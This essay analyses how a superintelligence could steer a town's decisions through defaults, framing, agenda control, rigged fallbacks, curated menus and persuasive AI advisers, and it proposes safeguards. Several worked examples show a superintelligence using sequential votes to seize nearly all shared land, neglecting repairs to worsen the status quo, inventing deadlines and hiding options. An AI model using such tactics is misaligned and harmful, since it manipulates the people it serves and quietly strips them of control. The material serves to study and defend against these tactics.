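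Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain, may also contribute. People outside the plan would give up spending money by joining, while those already in it would give up retirement savings by leaving. Madrian and Shea compare this with car insurance in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where motorists could choose a cheaper policy that restricted their right to sue. In New Jersey, where the cheaper policy was the default, 20% of policies carried the full right to sue. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, 75% did. Motorists in the two states may differ in other ways, but those differences would have to be large to produce a gap of 55 percentage points.

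A superintelligence would probably weaken some of these causes and strengthen others. It could let people reject a default just by saying "no", so they would save little effort by keeping it. But it would know far more about pensions than any personnel department, so its preset pension would be much better evidence of what to choose, and more people would have good reason to follow it. Taking good advice isn't obviously a loss of control, but it leaves people dependent on whether the superintelligence meant the default as advice and whose interests it was trying to serve.

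### From joining a plan to having more money

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied the long-run effect of automatic policies on savings at nine firms. They compared 62,430 employees who arrived in the year after a policy began with 55,937 who arrived in the year before. The firms had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (which raises an employee's contribution over time unless the employee objects), or both. Projecting from the first year of employment, as early studies had encouraged people to do, suggests that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income. When Choi and colleagues tracked savings for longer, the average increase was 0.6%. It was also 0.6% for automatic enrolment alone, and 0.2% for escalation alone.

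Much of the effect disappears because employees without automatic enrolment catch up by raising their contributions faster than those who have it. Many employees also decline automatic increases in their contributions. In a larger set of 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase, and that share had fallen to 29% by the third. Job changes reduce the effect further, because some employees leave too early to keep their employer's contributions, and those who leave withdraw 42% of the money in their accounts. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms is a small sample, and about 63% accepted the first increase in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. But when they applied Vanguard's acceptance rates to their own data, the estimated effect was still far below the early projections.

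So an architect who sets only one default may change little in the long run, because people get many later chances to do something else. To address this, Choi and colleagues suggest carrying an employee's contribution rate over automatically from one job to the next, which would give the architect a second default to set. A superintelligence that arranged every later decision as well as the first might keep most of the early effect, though employees who notice a smaller pay packet could still object each time.

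### The average nudge

The effect of the default on pensions might be unusually large. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 results from 212 publications, covering many kinds of nudge, and found a pooled effect of *d* = 0.43. The statistic *d* is the difference between the averages of the groups with and without the nudge, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. If people's inclination to choose an option follows a bell curve, a nudge of this size would raise an option from 50% of choices to about 67%, or from 10% to about 20%. On the same assumption, the jump from 37% to 86% in the pension plan amounts to a *d* of about 1.4, more than three times the average.

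Some readers found even an effect size of 0.43 too large to believe. In *How big is the effect of a nudge?*, Collins quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought the originally published figure of 0.45 was implausibly large for such small interventions, and Collins broadly agrees. Carolyn may have had an easier job than most choice architects, since Mertens and colleagues found that food choices responded up to two and a half times as strongly as behaviour in other areas.

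An average like this can be too high because of publication bias, the tendency to publish trials that worked more often than trials that didn't. Small trials can show large effects by luck, and if those with disappointing results go unpublished, the published ones exaggerate the effect. Mertens and colleagues reported a moderate bias of this kind. Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) replied that the bias was the most important finding, and that after an appropriate correction no evidence remained that nudges work. In the same year the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos reported that nudges had much smaller effects in trials by government nudge units than in academic trials.

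Defaults do seem to affect what people choose. Madrian and Shea's result comes from the records of thousands of employees at one company, and unpublished trials can't explain why most new staff there contributed exactly 3%. An average effect near zero could also include a few strong nudges among many useless ones. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues argue that no single intervention can produce the same results in all situations, and want researchers to study how nudges work instead of just reporting whether one worked in a particular place.

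The average effect of nudges understates what a superintelligent architect could do. Suppose nine out of ten ways of rewording a ballot have no effect and the tenth moves twenty voters in a hundred. Picking a rewording at random would move two voters in a hundred on average, while an architect who knew which one worked would move twenty. Maier and colleagues' criticism should worry an official who hopes that any textbook nudge will help, but it has little bearing on an architect who can tell in advance which ones will.

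### What happens when people have to choose

An obvious remedy for a powerful default is to remove it and make everyone choose. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested this with search engines in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). Google holds about 90% of the world market and spends $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices, so it evidently thinks defaults matter. The experiment followed 1,461 Americans on desktop computers for two months, using a browser extension to record their searches. At the start, 96% of them used Google.

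Some of the Google users had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then got help setting it. Others were offered $10 to make Microsoft's Bing their default for two days, after which nobody reminded them to change back. A larger group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a default.

When Google users had to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. But of those who had taken $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they faced the same choice. Most of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected. Many also said they had got used to it, so learning how good it was may not fully explain why they stayed. In the group offered money to change their default to Bing for two days, 81% accepted, and two months later Bing still had 46% of their searches. Of those still using it, 38% said they preferred it,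 and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or hadn't bothered.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to separate the effort of switching from inattention, which was not possible with the pension records. In their model, switching takes negligible effort, but 34% of users never think about the choice. These users keep the browser's default search engine even if they would strongly prefer the alternative.

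This suggests that active choice is a weaker remedy than it looks. It reaches people who weren't paying attention, but it doesn't give them the experience they would have gained under a different default. Years of using Google had left many people with too low an opinion of Bing, which they still held when they reached the choice screen. In the town, making every resident tick a box would stop unreturned ballots from counting for the park, but it wouldn't help residents judge a building unlike any they had used.

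Many people also resisted quite strong inducements. In the group offered $25, about a quarter of searches during the two weeks still went to Google, and 61% of users rated Google "a lot better" than Bing. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but cost consumers the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many would use Bing despite strongly preferring Google. Choice screens for new users of Google's own browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 points. A Bing default followed some time later by a choice screen worked better in their simulation, cutting Google's share by 15 points and leaving consumers about as well off as before.

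These are estimates for desktop users who take online surveys and are better educated than the average American. Trying things before choosing is still attractive, but somebody has to decide what people try first and for how long. It also suits search engines better than buildings, since a town can't build all five plans and live with each for two weeks.

### Asking for reasons

Framing is harder to remove than a default, because every option needs some description. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites a 1982 study by McNeil and colleagues in which describing medical treatments by their survival rates instead of their mortality rates made patients far more likely to consent. A superintelligence could show both rates, but it would still have to put one first.

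Mitchell's point that asking for reasons weakens framing effects is easy to believe of a patient considering an operation. If he tries to explain why he wants one that 90% of patients survive, he may notice that the other 10% die. Giving reasons helps less when the problem is what people believe. Before the search-engine experiment began, Allcott and colleagues asked all participants why they used their usual search engine, and 56% of the Google users mentioned that it was their browser's default. Yet almost none of those who then had to choose a search engine gave up Google. The experiment didn't test Mitchell's claim, since every group answered the question, but it shows that a person can recognise a default's influence and still follow it. Most of these users also had a good reason to use Google, since they thought it was better.

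Reflection also takes time. At half an hour each, a hundred decisions a week would take a resident fifty hours, more than a full-time job, not counting time spent discussing them with others. Participants in the search-engine experiment made about eleven searches a day, yet Allcott and colleagues estimate that a third of the participants never considered which engine they were using. Requiring an active choice about everything wouldn't solve this, because residents would tick more boxes, think less about each one, and probably start asking the superintelligence what to choose.

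Defaults are useful because they save people time. A resident who leaves the street lighting to a default has more time to think about what to do with the plot by the river. But the superintelligence that arranges the choices also influences which decisions seem to deserve that time. It can send a reminder about one vote and bury another in a list of routine business, and however carefully residents think about the first, that does nothing to limit its influence on the second. A town could guard against this by naming in advance the few kinds of decision that require an active choice and a period of discussion, and leaving the rest to defaults.

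### One default for everybody

New employees at the company Madrian and Shea studied all had the same default, but it affected them differently. It brought in people who would have saved nothing and lowered the contributions of some who would have saved more. These effects partly cancelled out, so the change in average saving understates how much the default influenced people.

A company that could predict each employee's choice could have raised participation without lowering the contributions of those who would have joined anyway. Suppose it had left alone the 37% who would have joined by themselves, contributing an average of 7.4% of pay, and automatically enrolled only the others. If participation had still reached 86%, with the extra members contributing 3%, average saving would have risen from 2.7% of pay to about 4.2%, instead of 3.8%. The increase would have been about 40% larger,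 just from varying whom the company enrolled. It could also have varied the contribution rate, the fund, and the wording and timing of the letter.

None of these pension studies tailored the arrangement to each person, so the measured effects of defaults don't yet set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could achieve through presentation. The evidence on AI advisers bears on how well AI systems can already do this kind of tailoring. A superintelligence might also sway some of the people who resisted these defaults. The 14% of new employees who stayed out of the plan turned down one particular offer, which put 3% of their pay in a money market fund. Some of them would presumably have turned down any pension, but others might have stayed in if the company had preset 1%, or had waited until after their first pay rise to enrol them.

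## The flying club's vote: what control of the options and their order achieves

People can reject a default in a few minutes, but they can't vote for a plan that isn't on the ballot or that an earlier vote has ruled out. The *agenda setter* decides which proposals go to a vote and in what order, and so controls which plans people can choose at each vote. Levine and Plott (1977), in *Agenda Influence and Its Implications*, describe testing this control on a flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft.

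Michael Levine, a legal scholar, and Charles Plott, an economist, helped write the agenda for the meeting. They wanted a particular fleet and had a fair idea what the other members wanted. Under their agenda, members voted on a series of narrower questions about the aircraft instead of comparing whole fleets. Each vote ruled out some possible fleets, and the club ended up with the one Levine and Plott wanted.

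Levine and Plott cautioned that one meeting proves little, since the club might have bought the same planes under any agenda. So they also ran committees in the laboratory and paid participants according to what the group chose. By varying the payments, they could set each participant's preferences and then check whether an agenda produced the outcome they intended. The agendas did so often enough for them to conclude that the effect was real. Payment makes the test cleaner than a real decision, because a participant knows exactly what each outcome is worth to her, while a resident comparing a library with a swimming pool may not.

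An invented club of nine members shows how such an agenda can work. The club can buy all four-seaters, all six-seaters or a mixture. Four members like the four-seaters best, then the mixture, then the six-seaters. Three members have the opposite ranking, and two like the mixture best and the six-seaters least. In head-to-head votes, the mixture would beat the four-seaters 5–4 and the six-seaters 6–3.

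Suppose the first question on the agenda is whether all the planes should be the same model. Seven members each favour a fleet with only one model, so they vote yes, which eliminates the mixture. The four-seaters then beat the six-seaters 6–3. If the first question had been whether the club wanted any six-seaters at all, five members would have said yes and the mixture would then have won. Both questions are sensible, and all nine members answered honestly.

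The three people who love six-seaters do worst. They help to get rid of the mixture, their second choice, and end up with their last. If they had looked one vote ahead, they could have voted against having a single model, and the mixture would have won. Levine and Plott assumed that members wouldn't look ahead, and that some would vote for whichever answer kept their favourite available.

### Three voters and three orders

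The order of votes can also decide the result when voters compare whole proposals two at a time, but only if majorities go round in a circle. Anna ranks A over B over C, Boris ranks B over C over A, and Clara ranks C over A over B. Anna and Clara prefer A to B, Anna and Boris prefer B to C, and Boris and Clara prefer C to A. So each proposal beats one of the others and loses to the other, and an agenda setter can pick the winner:

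- For A to win, B faces C first. B wins, and then A beats B.
- For B to win, C faces A first. C wins, and then B beats C.
- For C to win, A faces B first. A wins, and then C beats A.

Whichever proposal enters last wins, as long as the three vote honestly each time. Suppose instead that they look ahead, and the order is the one designed for A. If B wins the first vote, A will win the second, but if C wins the first vote, C will beat A. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between A and C. Boris prefers C to A, so he votes for C even though B is his favourite, and C wins.

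That defeats this agenda, but if the agenda setter expects it, she can use another. If A faces C first and B enters last, the first vote is in effect a choice between A and B, because A would beat B in the final vote and C would lose to B. Anna and Clara prefer A, so A wins. When voters look ahead, the agenda setter needs a different order, but here she can still get any result she could get before.

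Circles like this are not inevitable. If three voters each ranked three proposals at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in eighteen, would produce one. But a superintelligence that picked A, B and C from thousands of plans could look for three that produce a circle among the town's majorities. This would be harder if the town were only deciding how much to spend. People who want a middling amount can then usually find a majority against anyone who wants much more or much less, and the amount the middle voter prefers beats every other.

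### From any proposal to any other

McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that there is usually no such safe middle when a decision has two or more dimensions, such as the size of a building and its distance from the river. Unless some proposal can beat or tie with every other, which almost never happens, a series of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other, even to one that everybody likes less than some alternative. So an agenda setter who knows everyone's preferences can get whatever she likes, as long as people vote each time for the proposal they prefer. McKelvey (1979) extended the result in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* to nearly any preferences that vary smoothly from one proposal to the next.

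For example, suppose three neighbourhoods share a hundred hectares with a superintelligence that wants land for its computers. The superintelligence proposes new divisions, any two neighbourhoods can approve one, and each neighbourhood cares only about its own share.

| | North | East | West | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| After the first vote | 31 | 31 | 0 | 38 |
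| After the second vote | 0 | 32 | 1 | 67 |
| After the third vote | 1 | 0 | 2 | 97 |

In each vote, two neighbourhoods gain a hectare and outvote the third. After three votes, all three neighbourhoods are far worse off than at the start, even though a majority honestly preferred each new division to the one before.

### Voters who see it coming

For a long time, theory supported the idea that the foolish-looking neighbourhoods in this story would do better by thinking ahead. In 1984 the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that if an agenda setter must announce the whole agenda in advance and voters look ahead, she can reach only proposals within two majority steps of the starting point.

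Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, modelled an agenda setter who doesn't announce her proposals in advance. She makes each one after seeing how the last vote went, and voters correctly foresee what she will do. Although she can't bind herself to later proposals, for a wide range of decisions she gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, as long as there are enough rounds of voting.

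The neighbourhoods can work this out backwards. (Assume that where several divisions would suit the superintelligence equally well, it picks the one in the table.) If they reject the first proposal, they will still have 30 hectares each, and the superintelligence can use the two remaining votes to bring them to 0, 32 and 1. If they accept it, three steps will bring them to 1, 0 and 2. North and West each end up with one hectare more if they accept, so they do. West is right to vote for the proposal, even though it takes away all its land, because West would end up with less if the proposal were rejected.

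North and West would do much better if they agreed to refuse everything. But at the last vote, the superintelligence can offer any two neighbourhoods 31 hectares each by taking all the land from the third, so each neighbourhood has to fear that the other two will accept. An agreement would protect North and West only if they could make it binding, and in the model they can't.

The result holds if and only if the decision is *manipulable*, which means that for every outcome except the agenda setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority of voters prefer. Ali and colleagues show that sharing out money or land meets this condition. So does nearly any decision with three or more dimensions, if people prefer proposals closer to their own ideal. Decisions with one or two dimensions usually don't, so an agenda setter can get stuck at a compromise she can't improve on. She can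 avoid this by adding another issue, even one that everyone thought was settled. A superintelligence that couldn't get its way on the height of the market hall might combine the height, the bus timetable and the parking fees in one proposal.

This is a theorem, but it fits some facts about legislatures. Ali and colleagues cite findings that committee chairs in the United States Congress have disproportionate influence over policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with authority over procedure. Chairs may also be influential for other reasons, such as long experience.

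### How many votes it takes

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, thought that people had exaggerated the practical importance of McKelvey's result. They represent each voter's ideal as a point on a map and assume that voters prefer whichever proposal is closer to their own point. A *median line* is a line with no more than half the voters on either side. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every median line. It marks the middle of the electorate, and a small yolk means the voters nearly have a proposal that nothing can beat.

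A single vote can move the outcome away from the centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 1, an agenda setter who starts at the centre needs at least fifty votes to reach a proposal at a distance of 100, and the proposals have to make large swings back and forth across the map. Moving towards the centre never takes more than two votes. Moving outwards is harder still if each new proposal has to resemble the current one. With a radius of 1 and a rule that no proposal may differ from the last by more than 6, an agenda setter who is 10 from the centre can gain only about 0.6 in one vote, and one who is 30 from the centre can gain only 0.2.

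This is mostly consistent with Ali and colleagues' result, which guarantees the agenda setter her favourite outcome if there are enough votes. The yolk helps to show how many are enough. In their model too, a chain of majority preferences connects the final outcome to the starting point, with at most one link for each vote. So if voters care only about distance, the limit of twice the radius per vote should also apply there, even though the voters look ahead.

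The two papers give different impressions largely because they consider different decisions. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion, and probably to shrink as more people vote. A few thousand residents deciding where to put a park, and how large to make it, should then be fairly safe from an agenda setter who can hold only a few votes. When people divide land or money, there is no middle that most of them like, because everyone wants a larger share. Under simple majority rule, the agenda setter can then take everything in three votes, or nearly everything if people notice only whole hectares.

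Feld and colleagues also point out two assumptions that favour the agenda setter, that she knows what every voter wants and that voters will support proposals they barely prefer. A superintelligence would come much closer to meeting the first than a committee chair does. The second depends on the voters. The people of West might refuse to give up thirty hectares to end up with two instead of one, out of anger or because they doubted the calculation, and the plan would fail at the first vote.

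### The outcome if people say no

A superintelligence might instead make a single proposal and give people a veto. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied this arrangement for human officials such as school superintendents. The official proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, they get the *fallback*, a budget fixed by law that the official can't change. The official wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps from a sincere belief in education.

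Suppose a voter wants the town to spend $50 million on flood defences and minds overspending exactly as much as underspending. If the fallback is $20 million, rejecting the proposal leaves spending $30 million below what she wants, so she will accept anything up to $80 million. If the fallback is $45 million, she will accept only up to $55 million. When everyone's preferences are symmetrical like this, the voter in the middle decides the result, and an official who knows what that voter wants will propose the most she would accept.

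So the veto only protects the voter from doing worse than the fallback. She is as unhappy with $80 million as she would have been with $20 million, and the official gets everything else there was to gain.

Romer and Rosenthal draw the odd conclusion that voters can be better off if an official may spend some money without asking them. If the official can't spend anything without approval, the fallback is no spending at all, and our voter will accept up to $100 million to avoid having no flood defences. In another of their examples, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will approve for the new one, and if the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a sum that every one of them would like to cut.

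Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model on school districts in Oregon, where the law set each district's fallback at a sum based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. If the model is right, districts that spent little in 1916 should have larger school budgets than otherwise similar districts, because their voters face a worse fallback. If officials instead compete to offer what the middle voter wants, the fallback shouldn't affect the budget. They were still working on the test when they published, so the paper doesn't report a result.

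If the superintelligence sets the fallback as well as the agenda, it can get $70 million by setting the fallback at $30 million, or $100 million by setting it at zero. If nothing limits the fallback, it doesn't need to persuade anyone, because it can make the fallback $200 million and let people reject whatever it proposes. Formal deference then means nothing, even though the superintelligence would still carry out every decision faithfully.

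Nobody is likely to give an agenda setter that power openly, but it may have much the same power in practice. The highway department that proposes the new bridge presumably also maintains the old one. It can make the fallback worse by painting the railings late for ten years, without any change to the law that defines the fallback as "keep the existing bridge." A superintelligence that ran a town's services would have many such opportunities, and it would know which neglected repairs voters would mind most.

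### A perfect reasoner with a poor menu

The voter deciding on flood defences makes no mistakes. She knows what she wants, compares two amounts correctly and isn't swayed by pictures. She still ends up with $80 million because nobody offers her $50 million.

An architect can do this to a single person as easily as to a crowd. Suppose a resident can rank a thousand possible plans for the plot by the river and always chooses the best one he is shown. A superintelligence that shows him five plans can get him to choose anything from his favourite to his 996th favourite, by offering the plan it wants together with four that he likes less. Better reasoning wouldn't change his choice, because he already picks the best of the five.

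Grill defended adding and removing options by appealing to the psychology behind nudging, but removing an option also works on someone without the weaknesses that psychologists study. This makes it more reliable than framing in one respect, because the architect only has to find out which plans a resident would prefer to the one it wants him to choose, not which wording affects him.

The resident's main protection is that he can refuse. If he thinks only 300 of the plans are better than leaving the plot empty, the superintelligence can't make him choose any of the others, but it can still pick from those 300. Knowing about other plans also helps, because he can ask for one that is missing, but he can't ask for a plan that no human has thought of.

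In that case the superintelligence decided what to build, even if it did the resident no harm, because it used its knowledge of his ranking to choose which of hundreds of improvements he would get. He may have lost nothing, since without a superintelligence he would never have heard of the missing plan either, and he may like all five plans on the ballot better than anything the town's own architects could have drawn.

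### How long to make the menu

The benefit of showing people more plans depends on how the superintelligence picks them. If it picks at random, a longer menu helps a good deal. The best of five plans picked at random from the thousand will on average be the resident's 167th favourite, while the best of fifty will on average be about his 20th.

It does much less against a determined one. With fifty plans to show, a superintelligence could still get him to choose his 951st favourite. He would have to see 901 plans to be sure of seeing at least one of his top hundred, and reading them at ten minutes each would take 150 hours. He would presumably give up after the first few, so whoever ordered the list would have chosen the plans he actually considered.

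Any architect who wants to leave the choice to somebody else faces a dilemma. A short menu leaves out some options, and a long one has to list them in some order, so a busy reader will miss those near the end. Good intentions don't solve this, because even an architect who wants the resident to have his favourite must guess what it is, and the better the guess, the less the resident has left to decide.

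The dilemma is less severe if the reader controls the order. He could ask for the cheapest plans first, or those with the most trees, and the superintelligence would only be sorting. This works for qualities he can name and someone else can check, but it works badly for a building's charm, because he would have to ask the superintelligence which plans he would find charming.

A town can also read a list too long for any one resident. If 300 residents each read ten plans, they can cover a thousand plans three times over in under two hours each. A lottery could decide who reads which, and each reader could nominate one plan for a shorter list. The superintelligence would then no longer control the order, but each plan's chances would depend on three people who might have odd tastes. The superintelligence would still have written the thousand plans. But to steer the result, it would now have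 to leave a plan out of the whole collection, and outsiders would be more likely to notice that omission than one from a ballot of five.

### Opening the agenda

The simplest remedy for a monopoly over proposals is to let other people make them. In the flood-defence example, the official loses all her extra power if even one other person can propose an amount. That person can propose $50 million, which beats both $80 million and the fallback, and which no other amount can beat.

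An open agenda works less well when majority preferences form a cycle. Every proposal then loses to some other, so the result depends on when the proposals stop, and the last proposer can have much the same power as a sole agenda setter. Ali and colleagues describe an earlier model of this kind, in which legislators take turns proposing spending on local projects and the final proposer is effectively a dictator. A town that opened its agenda but let the superintelligence make the last proposal might gain very little.

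Opening the agenda may still be worthwhile even if the outcome remains somewhat arbitrary. Ingham (2013) argues that voting paradoxes are much less troubling where ordinary citizens determine policy themselves than where they have only a limited role. If a circle of majorities means that any of three plans could win, depending on who happened to propose what, the outcome is partly luck. The town then loses control of the result, but that seems less worrying than if one architect gains that control by working out in advance which plan will win.

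Amendments help for the same reason, provided that somebody other than the agenda setter can propose them. Ali and colleagues find that, with one agenda setter and voters who look ahead, several procedures all produce the same result, including ones that let the agenda setter revise her own proposals and ones that end the debate as soon as a proposal passes. If the superintelligence writes all the amendments, letting the neighbourhoods vote on as many as they like only helps the superintelligence.

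Having other people fix the fallback limits what an agenda setter can get in a single vote. It helps most when the fallback is close to what people want, as the difference between $55 million and $80 million shows. A town could write its own modest plan for the plot before asking the superintelligence for better ones, and build that if none of the others won. The town would also have to protect its plan from neglect, for instance by putting the money for it in a separate account.

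A good fallback is not enough if a series of votes can replace it. The neighbourhoods started with a fair division and lost nearly everything in three votes, because each result became the fallback for the next vote. Many parliaments avoid this by holding the final vote between the amended proposal and the original position. Under that rule, if the original position were equal shares, the superintelligence could at best take all of West's land and end up with 38 hectares instead of 97. The other two neighbourhoods would be safe. But the rule stops working if the superintelligence can bring back the same subject the following week, with the new division as the original position. So a town would also need to limit how often it reopens a question.

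The effect of deadlines is harder to guess. In an example from Ali and colleagues, there are four policies and the agenda setter starts from her least favourite. With one vote she gets her third choice, with two votes her second and with three her first. If there is no final vote and the process ends only when she stops or fails, she gets only her third choice, because voters know she could reopen any compromise they accept. So an agenda setter may benefit from inventing a deadline, and people should be suspicious of a superintelligence that says a decision can't wait until the summer.

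Some votes have to end. A town can't reopen its vote on a new hall once the hall is built, for example. But it could close the voting at a random time rather than a fixed one, so that nobody knew which proposal would be the last. In a model with no fixed end, which can also represent voting that might stop after any round, the agenda setter is never better off than with a single vote. But when people are dividing land or money by majority rule, she needs only three rounds' notice of the end to regain her power. Residents would therefore have to choose the closing time by a method the superintelligence couldn't predict or observe, perhaps by rolling dice in a room without microphones.

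## AI advisers: steering by systems that leave the decision to the user

A resident who can't read a thousand plans for the plot by the river could ask an AI which ones would suit him. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) calls a system that helps in this way a *Choice Engine*. It tailors information and recommendations to each person but leaves every option open. Sunstein was writing about consumers, who often lack information or have biases that harm their future selves. For example, somebody might buy a cheap car without working out what the petrol will cost.

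Choice Engines could avoid a weakness of nudges that treat everyone alike. The philosopher Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, mentions research in which warning labels on sugary drinks had only a small effect on people with poor self-control, and a stronger one on people who had no such problem and disliked the labels. An engine that knew its users could warn only those whom a warning would help. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that engines can do this while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity. People care about different things, so they must stay free to reject a recommendation, and personalisation helps an engine respect those differences.

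Sunstein admits that a company or a government could use an engine to exploit people's ignorance and biases instead of correcting them. He also warns that an engine could deceive or manipulate its users, or have biases of its own, including new ones that nobody can anticipate. He therefore wants legal safeguards. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) adds that engines might take account of harm to other people, and might "nudge or require" consumers to do so too. Requiring goes much further than nudging, because an engine that refuses to order a polluting car no longer leaves every option open.

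These safeguards deal with Choice Engines that serve the wrong people or make mistakes, but some critics worry most about the ones that work. A superintelligence that advised the town honestly and well would still affect what the town built.

### Who decides what a person would want

*Brave New Nudge*, the Cosmos Institute's reply to *Liberal AI*, says the engines would steer people towards what they would choose if they were "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". Somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Suppose a widower wants the covered market because his wife used to sell flowers in one. If the engine treats this reason as something he values, it will recommend the market. If it treats the reason as a bias, it may recommend the flats, where he could live when he can no longer manage the stairs. Even if the engine described both buildings accurately, its recommendation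 could depend on how it classified his reason.

An AI adviser could ask the user what he wants, but people's instructions leave a lot open. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey invited them to tell an AI how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some asked for sources, some for expert opinion and some for unpopular views. The answers were only a few sentences long, so people presumably care about more than they mentioned. But whoever fills in the rest is making decisions that the user never looked at.

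For some decisions, the user can't fill in what the system leaves out either. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) describes a student who picks computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also changing the jobs that degree leads to. A system can estimate his chance of finding work, but not what he will care about after ten years of doing it. Ji worries that rankings and probabilities make such a future look more settled than it is, even if the student has many careers to choose from.

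The Cosmos Institute essay also discusses John Stuart Mill's idea that people develop judgment by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years may lose the ability to notice a bad one. The essay cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who practised with ChatGPT scored 48% better on the practice work but 17% worse on exams taken without it. These results come from schoolwork and may not apply to decisions like buying a car.

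Which skills people lose also matters. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower someone who has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgment. Recognizing bad advice seems to be such a skill, and people get little practice at it with an engine that is nearly always right.

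### An adviser that asks questions

Koralus accepts that people will need AI to help them decide, because they will face more decisions than they can handle alone. But he fears that widespread nudging by AI would give them "autocomplete for life", in which their priorities come less and less from themselves.

Much of his complaint is about who controls the engine. He doubts that anyone would buy an AI that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked, and concludes that many personalised nudges make sense only if the system is largely under central control. That conclusion seems hasty, since people pay personal trainers to nag them. His point about accountability is stronger. If an engine shows one resident a photograph of a couple waiting for a flat and shows his neighbour a table of building costs, they have no shared experience to complain about. Each might find his own version reasonable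 without seeing that the differences between the versions decided the vote.

Koralus also thinks that central steering makes it harder for people to learn. Employees with final-salary pensions could safely accept what they were given without thinking, but that habit served them badly once pension systems changed. Any engine relies on a model of the world, and people who see every decision through that model have fewer chances to discover that it is out of date. This matters less if a superintelligence keeps its model more accurate than theirs, but it still matters for values because, as Koralus notes, people partly discover what they value by making decisions.

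Koralus's alternative is an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a topic, without trying to convert him, and the student may never find out what the tutor thinks. The aim is for the student to reach a judgment that would survive the questions he could reasonably be expected to consider. Koralus imagines someone in a hurry who would order fish and vegetables from a delivery service and would stand by that choice on reflection. A banner showing what is popular today makes him afraid of missing out, and he orders something he wouldn't have chosen if he had stopped to think. He still had every option, but the banner made it harder for him to reach a decision he could stand by.

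A tutor can steer the user by picking the questions, and Koralus acknowledges that a tutor's own view guides which ones come up. A resident may start to favour the flats if an adviser asks what the town will need in thirty years, or the market if it asks what he misses about the old high street. Both are fair questions, as were the questions about aircraft that led the flying club to the fleet its agenda setters wanted. Koralus could reply that a tutor who asks the resident only one of these two questions has failed by his standard, because the resident's judgment might not survive the other. But a resident has time for only a few questions out of hundreds, and he can't easily tell whether the ones he didn't hear would have changed his mind.

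Koralus therefore proposes that users own their advisers, keep their conversations private, choose which communities' questions the advisers draw on, and switch between advisers in an open market. The value of these proposals depends partly on how much an adviser can do to people who don't own it.

### Whether AI can talk people round

Koralus argues that choice architects can't steer every choice by rewording it, because researchers have had to work hard to find large framing effects. But a conversation gives an architect many more ways to influence a choice than a label does.

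*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

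Of the participants who opposed a policy before talking to an AI, 48% supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Suppose 40 of every hundred residents favour the market and an AI adviser persuades 48% of the other 60. If the original supporters didn't change their minds, about 69 would then favour it. That swing of 29 is far bigger than the two votes in a hundred that a rearranged ballot might produce, although answering a survey is easier than changing a vote.

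In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised average donations by about 7 pence, and the AI raised them by 21 pence.

These experiments test steering directly, because the researchers told each AI what result to aim for and measured how far people moved. The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also limited another AI to human speed and length, and it did as well as the coached debaters. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of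 *accurate* claims did. Participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

A town could apply this finding by limiting how much an adviser may write. That would remove the AI's advantage over a well-prepared human, but not its ability to persuade, because the coached debaters also moved people by nearly ten points. A superintelligence might also need fewer words than present systems if it knew which facts would matter most to each reader.

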